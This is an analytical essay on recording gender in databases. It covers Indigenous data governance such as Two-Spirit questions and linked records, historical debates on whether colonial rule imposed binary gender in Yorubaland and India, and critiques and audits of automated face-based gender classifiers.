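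The position paper also describes an attempt to put such values into practice. A team of Indigenous engineers, data scientists and scholars built Hua Kiʻi, a prototype app that recognises an object and supplies the Hawaiian word for it. They chose the app's purpose and how they would work, but they had to use existing software modules based on other models of language, and digital dictionaries that are often flawed because of colonial history. A nation that writes its own gender question would also have to work with existing systems. Its answers would be lost whenever a clinic referred a patient to a regional hospital whose system accepts only the ISO codes for sex.

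### A Two-Spirit question in British Columbia

The most concrete proposal for a form comes from the First Nations Health Authority, an Indigenous health body. Its *Recommendations for gathering 2S/LGBTQQIA+ Health and wellness data* draws on 36 publications to recommend a standard tool for British Columbia. (The abbreviation covers Two-Spirit, lesbian, gay, bisexual, transgender, queer, questioning, intersex and asexual people, among others.) Staff would ask separately about sex at birth and gender, and would offer at least three answers for gender, such as "female", "male" and "another gender" or "X".

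So far this resembles the Canadian census, except that "Two-Spirit" appears in neither question. The authority follows Pruden and Salway (2020), in *Meet the Methods series*, and puts the term in the question on ethnicity. On the sample form, people tick every category that applies, and "First Nations", "Métis" and "Inuit" are listed under "Indigenous". Below them is a separate line, "Are you Two-Spirit?", with the answers yes and no. Only Indigenous respondents should see this line.

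Moving the question solves one problem with the National Academies panel's version, because a woman who is also Two-Spirit can answer both "female" and "yes". The other problem remains, since the form still filters by Indigenous identity. A "yes" also looks the same for a Cree and a Haida patient, and it records neither the word that the patient's own people use nor anything about a role. A busy clinic might reasonably settle for that, provided nobody treats the total number of "yes" answers as a count of one kind of person.

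Most of the recommendations concern the people who run the system. The First Nations Health Authority wants to design and evaluate the tool together with Two-Spirit and LGBTQ Indigenous people, and to support their organisations in gathering and keeping their own data. It also recommends storytelling, sharing circles and learning on the land, because it doubts that statistics alone can capture the harm people have suffered. A patient can explain in a story what a receptionist said and why it hurt, but a health office also needs statistics to know what share of patients clinics turn away.

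Part of the authority's argument is that many people are wary of giving information to colonial institutions after a long history of harmful research, so a form from a body they trust should get more and better answers. This is plausible, but the document is a review of other people's recommendations and reports no trial comparing the new question with an ordinary one.

### What a linked record could hold

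In a 2025 blog post published by CASTAC, a group of anthropologists who study science and computing, an Indigi-Queer writer finds that diversity forms hide Two-Spirit people under gender or sexuality, when the term could belong to both or to neither. More radically, the post recommends linked data, the method behind Wikidata, as at least a better way of thinking about the problem.

Linked data consists of short statements, each of which connects one thing to another by a named relationship. A person can have any number of them, and none has to be about gender. Filomena Miranda's sister, the Aymara woman who is *chacha* twice, shows the difference this could make. A drop-down list would hold one fact about her, "woman". A linked record could hold these:

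| Subject | Relationship | Object |
|---|---|---|
| Miranda's sister | takes the place of | her father |
| Her father's place | has the standing of | *chacha* |
| Her community | has the standing of | *chacha* |
| Miranda's sister | governs together with | Filomena Miranda |
| Miranda's sister | ticks, on a Bolivian census form | "woman" |

The two reasons for her being *chacha* remain separate, and nobody has to translate the word. Each statement can also have a date and a source. When she leaves office, the first statement ends, and the record does not imply that her gender has changed. If the community's assembly is the source for her office and she is the source for the census answer, neither overrides the other, as one would have to in a single gender field.

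An ordinary database could store all this as well, if someone gave it a table for relationships. The gain comes from no longer requiring exactly one value. Someone still has to define the relationships, and doing so gives them much of the power that came with writing a drop-down list. *The Power to Structure* (Canning, Brown and colleagues, 2022) argues that the structure of such data affects what a record means as much as its vocabulary does. For example, Homosaurus, a linked vocabulary of LGBTQ+ terms, places its entry *Two-Spirit people* (2019) under "Sexual minorities", close to the classification that the CASTAC post describes as disrespectful.

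The post raises further doubts about its own proposal. Linked records need constant upkeep, people may not want such facts connected, and it is unclear whether old statements should expire. Privacy seems the most serious of these. Even if the names were deleted from the table above, the statements would still point to one woman in one community, because a more faithful record of someone's relationships makes it easier for a stranger to identify them.

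### Leaving the field empty

Programmers call an empty field NULL and usually treat it as missing data. The CASTAC post, drawing on the media scholar Jacob Gaboury, argues that an empty field can be informative because it may mean that someone rejected the question.

Current software makes that message easy to lose. In SQL, the standard language for querying databases, a person who left the gender question blank is missing both from a search for everyone whose gender is "male" and from a search for everyone whose gender is not "male". This happens because comparing anything with NULL, SQL's marker for an empty field, yields neither true nor false. An empty field also looks the same whether the person refused, found no answer that fitted or never saw the question. A designer would have to store the reason to treat the empty field as meaningful, but in a small place a record that someone declined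 to answer may reveal as much about them as an answer would.

*Identities Classified* (Kholan Bull, Marsh and Wagner, 2024) describes Social Networks and Archival Context (SNAC), a network that connects more than two million archival resources in the United States and elsewhere. SNAC avoids this by leaving the gender field blank for everyone, and its leaders argued for omitting gender entirely. The usual cataloguing rule offers "female", "male" and "unknown" but lets cataloguers write another term, so it is less restrictive than the CASTAC post suggests. However, the Library of Congress's cooperative programme for name records permits only "female" or "male".

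Leaving the gender field blank has had mixed results. We:wa was a *lhamana*, a role among the Zuni (A:shiwi) that English writers have often called a third gender, and had dealings with the United States government in the nineteenth century. With the field blank, no cataloguer will now enter We:wa as "male". But SNAC had no record for We:wa as a person. We:wa appeared only in the description of a photograph collection, in gendered language that software had copied from an older catalogue and that Kholan Bull and colleagues decline to repeat. They acknowledge that the blank fields may add to the silences in archives.

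Still, there is a good case for refusing to be recorded. Officials and ethnographers have already documented Indigenous lives extensively but badly, so a shortage of records is not always the problem. Kholan Bull and colleagues note that in some communities queer people belong without having to disclose anything. A form that requires a declaration changes the terms on which they belong. People may also doubt that answering will help them. The CASTAC post suggests that many organisations collect diversity data mainly to show that they are diverse. A nation can also refuse on its members' behalf, since control under OCAP includes control over whether a study happens.

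However, refusal may harm the people with the most reason to refuse, by making their mistreatment look less common than it is. In the hypothetical district of 10,000, clinics have turned away 20 of the 40 people who hold a local gender. If 15 of those 20 distrust the health office enough to leave its form blank, and only five of the other 20 do, the office will find that clinics turned away five of the 20 who answered, or 25%, when the true rate is 50%.

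Supporters of refusal can answer that a community does not always need a rate. A dozen people in a sharing circle could tell the health office which clinic turned them away, and nobody would have to enter anyone's gender in a database. This works where the problem is local and officials are willing to listen, but less well when a ministry demands figures before it will provide funding.

### Who speaks for a community, and whom it rejects

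If a community should decide, someone has to decide on its behalf. That could be an elected council, elders, Two-Spirit organisations or the people the record describes, and they may disagree. Kholan Bull and colleagues observe that a community never has one fixed voice. The Indigenous Protocol and Artificial Intelligence Working Group denies that a single Indigenous perspective exists, and its members stress that they do not speak for their own communities. The health authority's answer is to treat Two-Spirit and LGBTQ Indigenous people as the experts on data about themselves and to give them seats where officials make decisions. This is better than relying on a council alone, but an organisation's leaders can also be unrepresentative, and Elton Naswood avoids the word "Two-Spirit" at home on the Navajo Nation.

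Indigenous authority over gender data is a harder case when leaders are hostile to the people the data describe. Carroll and colleagues hold that Indigenous peoples retain the right to determine their own forms of government and rules of membership. In 2005 the Navajo Nation Council prohibited same-sex marriage, overriding a veto by the nation's president. The same council would have a strong claim to govern a data field for nádleehí. It might use the field well, but some of the people recorded in it would have reason to worry.

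The objection is a poor reason to keep the data in Washington, because governments of every kind treat minorities badly at times. The US federal government removed gender identity from hundreds of its own data collections in 2025 and 2026, and few people think it thereby lost the right to run a census. But supporters of Indigenous authority do have to decide why they value it. If they value it because it produces better categories, their support should depend on the categories, whereas if they value it as part of self-government, they have to accept that some nations will offer only two gender options.

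Individuals need protection from their own community. One workable arrangement would let a nation define its terms and govern the combined data, while each person decides whether to be listed under a term. A council could then refuse to publish a count of nádleehí but could not list someone as one without that person's consent. If elders and an individual disagree about whether a role applies, a record could keep both statements and name the source of each. A clinic that only wants to address a patient politely can go by the patient's word.

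People outside the community's formal membership need a different safeguard. In Canada, "Status" means registration under the federal Indian Act, which until 1985 removed Status from First Nations women who married men without it. A tool limited to registered members would carry that exclusion into the data. The health authority therefore endorses including First Nations people with and without Status, as well as Inuit and Métis, wherever they live, including someone who has moved to Vancouver because relatives were hostile.

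### Small numbers and comparison

Local possession of data can make privacy worse. A clerk at a national statistics office will probably never meet the four Two-Spirit people in a village, but a clerk at the band office may be related to one of them. Researchers quoted in University Affairs' *Indigenous engagement guide calls on academics to self-reflect and advocate* accepted that Indigenous sovereignty over information is necessary, but worried about breaching confidentiality if they showed data to participants. A nation can own data collectively without letting everyone see it. It can ask a regional body to hold the individual answers and send back only totals, or bring in outside staff to handle the data. The nation would give up some direct possession to protect its members, a choice that OCAP leaves to it.

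Nations can combine figures based on local categories, although critics also worry that such categories cannot be compared and that each nation's figures would be useless to anyone else. Suppose three nations each record a role of their own, held by 12, nine and 15 people, and find that clinics have turned away six, three and three of them. Each nation can keep its own figures private and use them to decide which clinic to visit. Together, they can report that clinics turned away 12 of 36 people, or 33%, compared with 1% of men and women nearby. They can do this without deciding that the three roles are the same gender, because the comparison is about how clinics treated people who hold any of them.

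The pooled figure could support a complaint to the provincial ministry. It would not show which nation has the most gender-diverse people, since each may define its role differently. National statisticians would need a common definition to rank the nations, and the three nations could reasonably refuse to provide one.

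## Did colonial rule impose binary gender? The historical evidence

The case for Indigenous authority over gender data rests on self-government, so it would hold even if a nation had always recognised only two genders. The argument that a male/female field continues colonial rule depends much more on history. It combines three claims: some societies had more than two genders, or none, before colonial rule; colonial states suppressed those arrangements; and the suppression still shapes what people think. Someone can accept any of these without the others, and the evidence for them varies greatly in quality.

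### Yoruba society before British rule

The Nigerian sociologist Oyèrónkẹ́ Oyěwùmí made the boldest claim in *The Invention of Women* (1997), which gave Lugones her main example of a society without gender. She argued that among the Oyo-Yoruba, in what is now western Nigeria, a person's standing depended on seniority. Bakare-Yusuf sets out the argument fairly before attacking it in *Yoruba’s Don’t Do Gender*.

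Part of Oyěwùmí's argument concerns language. She argued that *okunrin* and *obinrin*, which dictionaries translate as "man" and "woman", mark only anatomy, and she coined "ana-male" and "ana-female" as replacements. Yoruba has no separate words for son and daughter, or for brother and sister. Its third-person pronouns distinguish older people from younger ones but do not mark gender.

Everyone born into a family compound, male or female, was *oko* to a woman who married into it, and she was their *aya*. "Husband" and "wife" are poor translations of these words, since a woman was *oko* to her brother's wife. A new *aya* ranked lowest, as if she had just been born, but she outranked those who arrived after her. A woman might be junior in her husband's compound and senior in the one where she grew up. Oyěwùmí concluded that wives ranked low because they were outsiders, not because they were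 female.

Oyěwùmí described two kinds of body and a word for each, so her work is not evidence of more than two genders, though some critics of databases cite it that way. A Yoruba clerk before British rule could have filled in a column headed "sex" with two values. But if she is right, he would have had little reason to organise the rest of the file around sex.

Bakare-Yusuf agrees that seniority mattered and that scholars should not assume gender organises every society. But she points out that the rule about insiders and outsiders, though not defined by sex, affected women and men differently because women were generally the ones who moved when they married. Women were also mainly responsible for raising children and cooking for the family. Oyěwùmí's examples of women who hunted, fought or ruled do not contradict this pattern, since most patriarchal societies have had a few such women.

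Oyěwùmí's distinction still holds, because a daughter of the compound did outrank an incoming wife. But if a society expects most women and hardly any men to spend their adult lives as outsiders, it is organised partly by gender. Bakare-Yusuf adds that appeals to seniority can conceal other kinds of power. Her example is Nigerian students who do not challenge an abusive teacher because they fear disrespecting a senior.

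The Ghanaian gender specialist Apusigah is more sympathetic but reaches a similar conclusion in *African Feminisms* (2006), a special issue of the philosophy journal QUEST. She welcomes Oyěwùmí's attack on careless Western scholarship, but notes that Oyěwùmí treats bridewealth as a transfer of sexual and paternal rights to the husband without asking what this meant for the wife. She also argues that the existence of a few female chiefs and religious leaders does not show that a whole society had no gender.

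Apusigah also finds a problem with how gender is defined. She uses "gender" for relations between females and males, whether equal or unequal, while Oyěwùmí uses it for a ranking by sex. A society without that ranking could still have gender in Apusigah's sense, so the two might agree on every fact about a Yoruba compound and still disagree about whether it had gender. The Nigerian philosopher Adéṣuyì accepts that Oyěwùmí's conclusion follows from her premises but rejects the argument as unsound.

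In a later restatement, Oyĕwùmí says the book documented "the social construction of gender in Yorùbá society", and stresses that gender has a history. This is easier to defend than the claim that Yoruba society had no gender. Segato (2003) compared three rival interpretations of Yoruba gender and thought that each author's politics had shaped the interpretation. All three nevertheless found that the tradition did not treat gender as an essence, which is probably the safest conclusion to draw from the debate.

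### Counting roles in Native North America

Lugones took her North American evidence from Paula Gunn Allen, a writer of Laguna Pueblo descent. Vieira (2024) summarises it in *María Lugones e Rita Segato*. Allen described many peoples, including the Iroquois, Cherokee and Navajo, as "gynecratic", meaning that women held much of the power. Women could go to war, decide what happened to captives, speak in men's councils and choose whom to marry. By Vieira's count, Allen also listed more than 88 peoples who regarded homosexuality positively. Vieira also cites Michael Horswell, who found that more than 150 Native North American societies accepted a gender role for males outside the usual two, and that about half of those societies had a counterpart for females.

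Allen's evidence fits poorly with the theory it was meant to support. People can say that women held power only if they can tell who the women are, so a gynecracy has gender, even if it ranks the genders differently from Europe. Accepting homosexuality is also different from recognising a further gender, and a society could do either without the other.

The totals also need caution. Allen's list counts every people equally, whether it had millions of members, like the Aztecs and the Maya, or a few hundred. Such a list includes a people only if someone wrote something down, so a people may be missing because no observer asked. Vieira criticises Lugones for generalising from the Yoruba to societies across the Americas.

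The evidence for particular roles is much better than the evidence for totals across a whole continent. The Diné *nádleehí* and the Zuni *lhamana* are roles with recognisable duties, each named in the people's own language, and We:wa is one documented person who held such a role. Critics could rely on cases like these without claiming anything about all Indigenous peoples.

### Segato's patriarchy before conquest

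The Argentine anthropologist Rita Segato, who studied Yoruba religion in Brazil, starts from the same theory of coloniality as Lugones but disagrees with her about gender before colonization. Segato's essay *Gender and Coloniality* (2021) argues that communal societies already had a patriarchal order, which she calls "low-intensity" patriarchy. In her account, gender in these societies was dual, and although men had more prestige, each gender was complete in itself and had its own politics. In the modern binary, she argues, men came to stand for humanity in general and women became a special case.

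Vieira reports that Segato relies on ethnographies and historical documents showing that what people now call masculinity and femininity carried different prestige. The same sources describe practices that Segato calls transgender among the Warao of Venezuela, the Cuna of Panama and the Javaé of Brazil, and in the Inca world. Her account therefore allows for a society with two unequal genders and accepted ways of moving between them. The Inuit *sipiniq* would fit this description better than that of a third gender.

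Segato's argument from myth is less persuasive than the ethnographic evidence. She holds that a society whose founding myth explains an inequality between men and women cannot be free of patriarchy. But people often keep myths that no longer match how they live, and outsiders who recorded a myth may have changed it.

Segato's account also offers an answer to Lugones's starting question of why colonised men so often tolerated violence against colonised women. Gómez (2025), in *Reflections on the Coloniality of Gender*, explains that both Lugones and Segato thought colonial rule had co-opted these men. Segato thought this was possible because village men already had a status to defend. Colonial rule could then reorganise gender from within while "maintaining the appearance of continuity". If she is right, villagers might have seen only the old categories, which now carried much more power.

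Indigenous thinkers disagree about this too. Gómez cites Julieta Paredes (Aymara) and Lorena Cabnal (Maya Q'eqchi' and Xinka) for the view that ancestral and Christian patriarchies combined. Moira Millán, a Mapuche novelist and activist, holds that her people had no patriarchy before the conquest. In her account, a person's *newen*, a force or spirit of the earth, determined whether they became a healer, a chief or a warrior, and women and men could be any of these. Paredes and Millán may both be right about their own peoples. Segato warns against generalising. An AI developer who wanted to represent "the Indigenous view" of precolonial gender would have to choose between these accounts or, preferably, say which people each one describes.

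### What words, rituals and old reports can show

Language is weak evidence about how people treated one another. Turkish and Finnish each use one pronoun for "he" and "she", yet Ottoman society still distinguished men from women. Bakare-Yusuf compares this gap between language and practice to the gap between law and practice in South Africa, where an admirable constitution has not removed the obstacles that Black citizens face. She also doubts that anyone can recover the original meaning of *obinrin*, because historically oral cultures have no old dictionaries to consult. A distinct word for a role is better evidence than a missing pronoun, since people seldom keep a name for something they never notice. But the word alone does not show how they regarded the people who held the role.

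*The Shadow of Empire* (Goetz, Ortiz and Hariharan, 2025) reviews scholarship that places hijras in the Ramayana and Mahabharata, at the Mughal court, and at births and weddings, where they gave blessings. Their ritual role shows that communities had a place for them, though not necessarily a good one. Goetz and colleagues call this conditional acceptance within a hierarchy, and do not claim that hijras were free from stigma.

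Transgender women interviewed for the study who worked on the streets of Chennai thought that the old religious roles had been narrow, that hardly anyone would have come out before colonial rule, and that India was more accepting now. But Rose Venkatesan, another interviewee, said that without British colonialism India would be the most accepting country in the world. None of them can know what people thought in 1700, though the Chennai women could speak from experience about the present. They said that trans women in North India could more easily make a living from blessings and ritual dances. They themselves did not want to be revered but still unequal, and preferred ordinary jobs as cleaners or office staff.

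Yoruba religion shows a similar mixture. According to *Women in Yoruba Religions*, a Reading Religion review of a book by Olademo, priestesses in traditional worship have the same prestige as priests, although Olademo regards patriarchy as a global phenomenon. A historian who studied only religious roles could therefore misjudge gender relations in the household.

Old documents often use categories that do not match the ones historians are looking for. Mughal "eunuchs" were castrated men, some of whom served at court. Some joined hijra communities, but the groups were not the same, so a court eunuch's power is not proof that hijras were powerful. The writers of colonial reports were also often hostile. A fur trader's uncertainty about whether Ozaawindib was a man or a woman is decent evidence that Ozaawindib did not fit the trader's categories, but poor evidence of how the Ojibwe understood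 Ozaawindib.

These sources support the claim that some societies recognised roles outside the two that Europeans expected. How many genders these societies had depends partly on what counts as a gender. The sources do not establish that any of them had no gender. Some states outside Europe also sorted people into male and female for their own reasons, as Tang China did in its household registers.

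### The register of "eunuchs"

The evidence that colonial states suppressed such roles is much stronger, because officials wrote down what they were doing. In *Governing Gender and Sexuality in Colonial India* (2019), which Goetz and colleagues rely on, the historian Jessica Hinchy uses British records to reconstruct the campaign against hijras. Officials called hijras "habitual sodomites" and "corruptors of youth". In 1871 the colonial government passed the Criminal Tribes Act, which treated whole communities as hereditary criminals. Officials used a separate part of the Act, on "eunuchs", mainly against hijras.

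The Act required provincial governments to register the names and property of eunuchs they suspected of kidnapping or castrating children, or of sodomy. Anyone on the register who wore women's clothes or performed in public risked arrest, and the Act also barred them from adopting. These rules threatened the income hijra households earned by performing at births and weddings, and made it harder for a guru to pass anything on to a successor. Hinchy argues that officials hoped the community would gradually die out.

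The colonial state had therefore created a record of people outside the ordinary categories of man and woman in order to eliminate them. Databases are more often criticized for leaving such people out, but a hijra in the 1870s would have been safer if the police had kept no such list. It matters who holds this information, because what helps a health office find people whom clinics turn away can also help a magistrate find people to arrest.

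But the register did not recognise a third gender. The Act defined eunuchs as persons "of the male sex" who admitted to being impotent or appeared so on medical inspection. Officials saw a hijra in a sari as a defective man in women's clothes, so they still classified everyone as either a man or a woman. This fits fairly well with Lugones's later account, in which colonisers judged the colonised by the standard of a man and found them deficient.

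The government applied the eunuch provisions only in some provinces, and Hinchy found that enforcement depended heavily on the individual magistrate. Princely states, where Indian rulers kept control of most domestic affairs, had more freedom to follow local custom. Police also selectively used Section 377 of the Indian Penal Code, enacted in 1860, to harass hijras and others. It banned "carnal intercourse against the order of nature" but did not mention gender. Because hijras survived these measures, the Act is better evidence of what officials wanted than of what they achieved.

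University of Waterloo's *The Invention Of Women*, a short summary of Oyěwùmí's book, describes how British rule in Yorubaland, by contrast, introduced laws and records that fixed people as men or women and passed property down the male line. Clear lines of ownership made it easier to tax people and seize land. Gómez adds that females lost land and were shut out of leadership. This case comes closer to what critics mean by an imposed binary, because the categories in official records changed who could inherit property.

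Bakare-Yusuf doubts that colonial rule could have introduced gender where nothing like it existed, though she does not deny that it was disruptive. Enslaved Africans kept parts of their religion and art through the Atlantic crossing, which was far more violent than indirect rule in Nigeria. She asks why, if those survived, an egalitarian order between the sexes would have disappeared so easily. She suspects a "cultural fit" between British ideas about gender and something already present in Yoruba life. Her comparison with the Atlantic crossing is not entirely fair, because people can preserve songs in private but need a court to uphold their land rights. Still, many Yoruba men probably found the new rules convenient and helped to enforce them.

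In India, the colonial government persecuted a group that did not fit the gender binary, while in Nigeria it tied property to sex. These are different policies, and neither shows what colonial governments did everywhere. A critic who wants to connect a modern form to a colonial policy should name the policy and preferably trace the rule or category from the policy to the form.

### Do the old laws still shape attitudes?

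In a 2016 survey cited by Goetz and colleagues, 57% of Indian respondents agreed that transgender people have a form of mental illness, and more than half agreed that they violate the country's traditions. The survey cannot show that British rule caused these opinions, as writers often claim, because it has no comparison with an India that the British did not govern.

Goetz and colleagues used the nearest available comparison, between the parts of India that Britain ruled directly at independence and the parts it ruled through princes. They reasoned that if colonial law made people more hostile towards transgender people, areas that had been under direct rule should be more hostile today. They believed they were the first to try to measure such an effect in India.

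They had no suitable opinion data, so they used politicians. Pink List India, an organisation that tracks politicians' positions on LGBTQ+ rights, had rated members of the parliament elected in 2019 on seven yes/no items. Goetz and colleagues added these into a seven-point scale and estimated, in simplified form:

support = a + b × (percentage of the constituency's land under direct rule) + controls

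The number b is the change in support with each additional percentage point of direct rule. The controls included each member's party, sex, education and occupation, whether they were the incumbent, whether the seat was reserved for a disadvantaged group, and population density.

Across all seats, the estimate was statistically indistinguishable from zero. Goetz and colleagues had expected this, because a politician with a safe seat can ignore local opinion. The estimated effect grew as they narrowed the sample to seats won by 5% or less, then 2%, then 1%. In the seats won by 1% or less, moving from fully indirect to fully direct rule was associated with about one point less support for transgender rights.

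The result depends on whether a politician's record reflects what voters think. Members who won narrowly have good reason to follow voters on an issue that might lose them the seat, but nobody has shown that transgender rights is such an issue. A low score can also mean that the member said nothing, because one of the seven items was whether the member had spoken up on trans rights. A member who had never been asked about trans rights would fail that item, just as an opponent would.

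The scale also mixed subjects, because two items concerned Section 377, which is mainly about sex between men. When Goetz and colleagues used only the item on speaking up about trans rights, the pattern held. They are therefore less likely to have measured attitudes to homosexuality by mistake, but the problem of silence remains.

A more serious weakness is the small sample. Few of Parliament's 543 elected seats were won by 1% or less. Goetz and colleagues call the numbers in their stricter tests "concerningly low". If there were 20 such seats, ten from each kind of rule, lowering one member's score by five points would shift that group's average by half a point, or half the reported effect.

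In the study's three larger samples, women in parliament were more supportive of transgender rights than men, but in the smallest sample men were more supportive. Goetz and colleagues reasonably dismiss this reversal as probably a fluke of the small sample. But the one-point effect of direct rule comes from the same sample, so they would need a reason to trust that effect and not the reversal.

As confirmation, they note that the effect grows steadily as the seats become more competitive. They also plotted the estimate across many thresholds, so they cannot have picked the single cut-off that suited them. But the steady trend is weaker confirmation than it looks, because every seat won by 1% is also in the 2% and 5% groups. If a handful of very close seats happened to show a strong pattern, the estimate would grow as other seats dropped out, even if competition had nothing to do with it.

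Geography is another possible explanation. Safe seats were common in Rajasthan, Gujarat and Madhya Pradesh, which are conservative today and were largely under princely rule. Excluding those seats could make the remaining areas of indirect rule look more tolerant. Goetz and colleagues reply that nearly all of them were already excluded at the 5% threshold, and that the effect kept growing at 2% and 1%. This addresses the growth below 5%, but not the change between the full sample and the 5% group.

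The comparison also depends on why the British ruled some places directly. Goetz and colleagues found no sign that officials chose territory because of local attitudes to gender. But the British did tend to conquer productive farmland first, and those areas might differ today in income, religion or caste, which the study could not control for. The economist Lakshmi Iyer found that areas under direct rule also received less investment in schools and health. If worse schooling made people there less tolerant, colonial rule would still be partly to blame, but because of underinvestment rather than the register of eunuchs.

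The authors treat their conclusion as tentative and describe even flawed numbers as a useful step. That is fair, provided anyone who cites the one-point effect also cites the null result across all seats. At most, the study gives a slight reason to think that direct rule had a lasting effect. The null result is also only weak evidence against such an effect, since the measure was so crude.

Other research makes a lasting effect plausible. Goetz and colleagues cite findings that people in Central Africa trust medicine less where colonial medical campaigns were more active, and that former British colonies are more likely to have kept laws against homosexuality. But a law can stay in force for reasons unrelated to public opinion, and parents may pass on mistrust of doctors to their children more easily than the views of colonial officials.

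### What a better survey would need

Goetz and colleagues propose a large, nationally representative survey, which would replace politicians' statements with answers from the public. It would ask about religion, caste and income, and record each person's district so that researchers could match the districts to the old borders. They also want separate questions about "hijra", "transgender" and "thirunangai", a Tamil term. Separate questions matter because someone might welcome a hijra's blessing at a wedding but refuse to rent a flat to a transgender office worker.

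The number of respondents would no longer be such a problem. If 50% of people under former indirect rule supported a given right and 45% did under former direct rule, a simple random survey would need roughly 1,600 people from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. It would need more if it sampled whole villages, because neighbours tend to think alike. It would also have to cover many former princely states, since 5,000 interviews in only two would mostly reflect what was peculiar to those two.

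Researchers would still need a comparison in which whether an area came under British or princely rule was close to accidental. Goetz and colleagues suggest using the Doctrine of Lapse, under which the British for a time annexed princely states whose ruler died without a natural heir. Whether a prince had a son presumably had little to do with how his subjects treated hijras. Too few constituencies changed hands this way for the 2025 study to use the method, but a survey with district-level data might make it workable. Researchers could also compare villages on either side of an old princely border.

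To connect any difference to the Criminal Tribes Act, researchers should also compare directly ruled districts where officials enforced the eunuch provisions with those where they did not, and ask people in both about an unrelated minority. If people in the districts with registers were more hostile to hijras but no more hostile to the other minority, the register would be a much more convincing explanation.

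Such a survey could show whether direct rule left more hostility than indirect rule. It could not measure the whole effect of colonialism, because British ideas also reached the princely states. If those ideas changed attitudes everywhere, the survey might find no difference even if colonialism had a large effect.

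## Is automated gender classification a continuation of colonial measurement?

Under the Criminal Tribes Act, a medical inspection could settle whether someone was a "eunuch", regardless of what that person said. Automated gender recognition, software that assigns a gender to a person from a face, voice, name or other data, also leaves the decision to an outsider. Some critics argue that the software continues the work of scientists who measured bodies to rank peoples, and that this history explains why it uses two labels and whom it misclassifies.

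### Three premises about bodies and faces

Scheuerman, Pape and Hanna (2021), in *Auto-essentialization*, give the fullest version of this argument. They coined the title word for the use of automated tools to present a social category as a fixed essence readable from the body, at present mostly from the face. Their argument has three premises:

1. Scientists of the colonial period ranked peoples partly by how different their women and men looked.
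2. Physiognomists, who claimed to read character from facial features, made the face a place to look for a person's race and worth.
3. Developers of face classifiers assume that a face shows whether someone is male or female.

"Auto-essentialization: Gender in automated facial analysis as extended colonial project" (Scheuerman, Pape and Hanna, 2021) argues that gender classifiers extend a colonial project because they treat the gender binary as a biological fact and white faces as the model of it.

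The first premise draws on historians' work on people such as the physician Havelock Ellis. Ellis claimed that white women had broad hips because babies of the "highest human races" had larger heads. He called the pelvis of Black women the narrowest and flattest, and disparaged Jewish people by claiming that their men had wide hips and their women narrow ones. A sharp contrast between women and men thus became a sign of an advanced people. This fits Lugones's view that colonisers reserved the status of man or woman for themselves.

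Scheuerman and colleagues support the second premise with the example of the Italian criminologist Cesare Lombroso, who used skull measurements from southern Italian prisoners and colonised peoples to argue that some groups were born criminal. In the 1930s, Belgian scientists measured skulls and features in Rwanda and ranked Tutsi, Hutu and Twa as separate races. From 1933, identity cards recorded the holder's group, and killers relied on those cards in the 1994 genocide.

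Andersen (2025), in *Binary Optics*, proposes a longer history. The title refers to a way of seeing people as one of two genders, which Andersen thinks passed from colonial classification into algorithms. The history starts with slavery's records of race and gender, continues through the measurement of skulls and faces and the statistics of nation states, and ends in computer code. Including the statistics is helpful because they suggest how the categories could have reached software. A developer who has never heard of physiognomy may still have copied "male" and "female" from a government form. But the paper is a three-page outline of a doctoral project. It contains no data and doesn't trace the categories through any particular form or program.

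### What the classifiers do, and whom they get wrong

Face classifiers learn from labelled photographs. To classify a new photograph, the program finds the face, crops it, adjusts the size and lighting, extracts features and returns a label.

SexNet, a neural network that Golomb, Lawrence and Sejnowski described in 1991, was among the first automated gender classifiers. According to Scheuerman and colleagues, its developers thought the face held signs of sex, independent of hair and make-up, that the human brain could detect. SexNet misclassified 8.1% of faces, while people misclassified 11.6%. A year later, Brunelli and Poggio used 16 geometric measurements of the face instead. The most important were the distance from eyebrow to eye, the thickness of the eyebrows and the width of the nose. Their program correctly classified 92% of the faces used to build it and 87.5% of new ones. Most of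 the people photographed were white undergraduates.

Scheuerman and colleagues take such errors as a sign that faces do not divide neatly in two. The errors alone cannot show this, since a classifier can misread a poor photograph even when the trait it is meant to detect is real. A perfect score would not have proved that faces do divide neatly, because the program may have been measuring grooming as much as anatomy. Two of the three most useful measurements concerned eyebrows, which many women pluck.

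The next quarter-century of research rarely questioned the two labels. In *The Misgendering Machines*, Keyes (2018) read 58 papers on automated gender recognition, published from 1995 to 2017 in seven leading outlets for pattern recognition. Of these, 94.8% treated gender as binary, 72.4% as impossible to change and 60.3% as a matter of physiology. In one paper, the researchers wrote of a face labelled female, "we suspect it is a man in a wig!" Keyes counted a paper as binary even if it only described a dataset with two labels, without comment, so some of the 94.8% may not reflect a considered choice. The other three papers didn't discuss what they meant by gender, and none of them rejected the binary.

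Keyes also read 12 studies that used such software to research people's behaviour, mostly on social networks. None mentioned trans people. One compared the software's classifications with what Twitter users wrote about themselves, and found that they matched for 82% of users who used words such as "wife" or "mom" and 86% of those who used words such as "husband" or "dad". Later research is only a little different. In *From language to algorithm*, Thieme, Saunders and Ferreira (2024) reviewed 50 papers on face and gender recognition and found seven that considered trans and non-binary people.

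In *How We've Taught Algorithms to See Identity*, Scheuerman, Wade and colleagues (2020) examined the documentation of 92 image databases. Nearly all used the same two gender labels, "male" and "female", while their racial categories varied greatly. Few of the databases' creators gave a source for their categories or explained how people decided which label to give each face. A developer who trains a classifier on one of these databases therefore relies on other people's guesses, usually with no way to check them.

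Two audits then measured how often the software misclassified different groups. For *Gender Shades* (2018), Buolamwini and Gebru collected the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. They labelled each person as male or female from name, title and appearance. A dermatologist made the final decision on each person's skin type, using a six-point scale that Buolamwini and Gebru reduced to "lighter" and "darker". In April and May 2017 they ran the portraits through gender classifiers from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++. The table shows the share of each group that the software misclassified.

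| Product | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% |

Overall accuracy, between 87.9% and 93.7%, hid these differences. (Scheuerman and colleagues, in the 2021 paper, cite 34.4% as a false positive rate, but in the original it is the gap between the best- and worst-classified groups.) Poor photographs do not fully explain the pattern. The South African portraits were of good and even quality, yet Microsoft's product misclassified 23.8% of the darker-skinned women in them and no one else. Buolamwini and Gebru suggest that skin colour may not be the whole cause either, because darker-skinned women may have had facial shapes, or ways of presenting themselves as women, that were rare in the training photographs.

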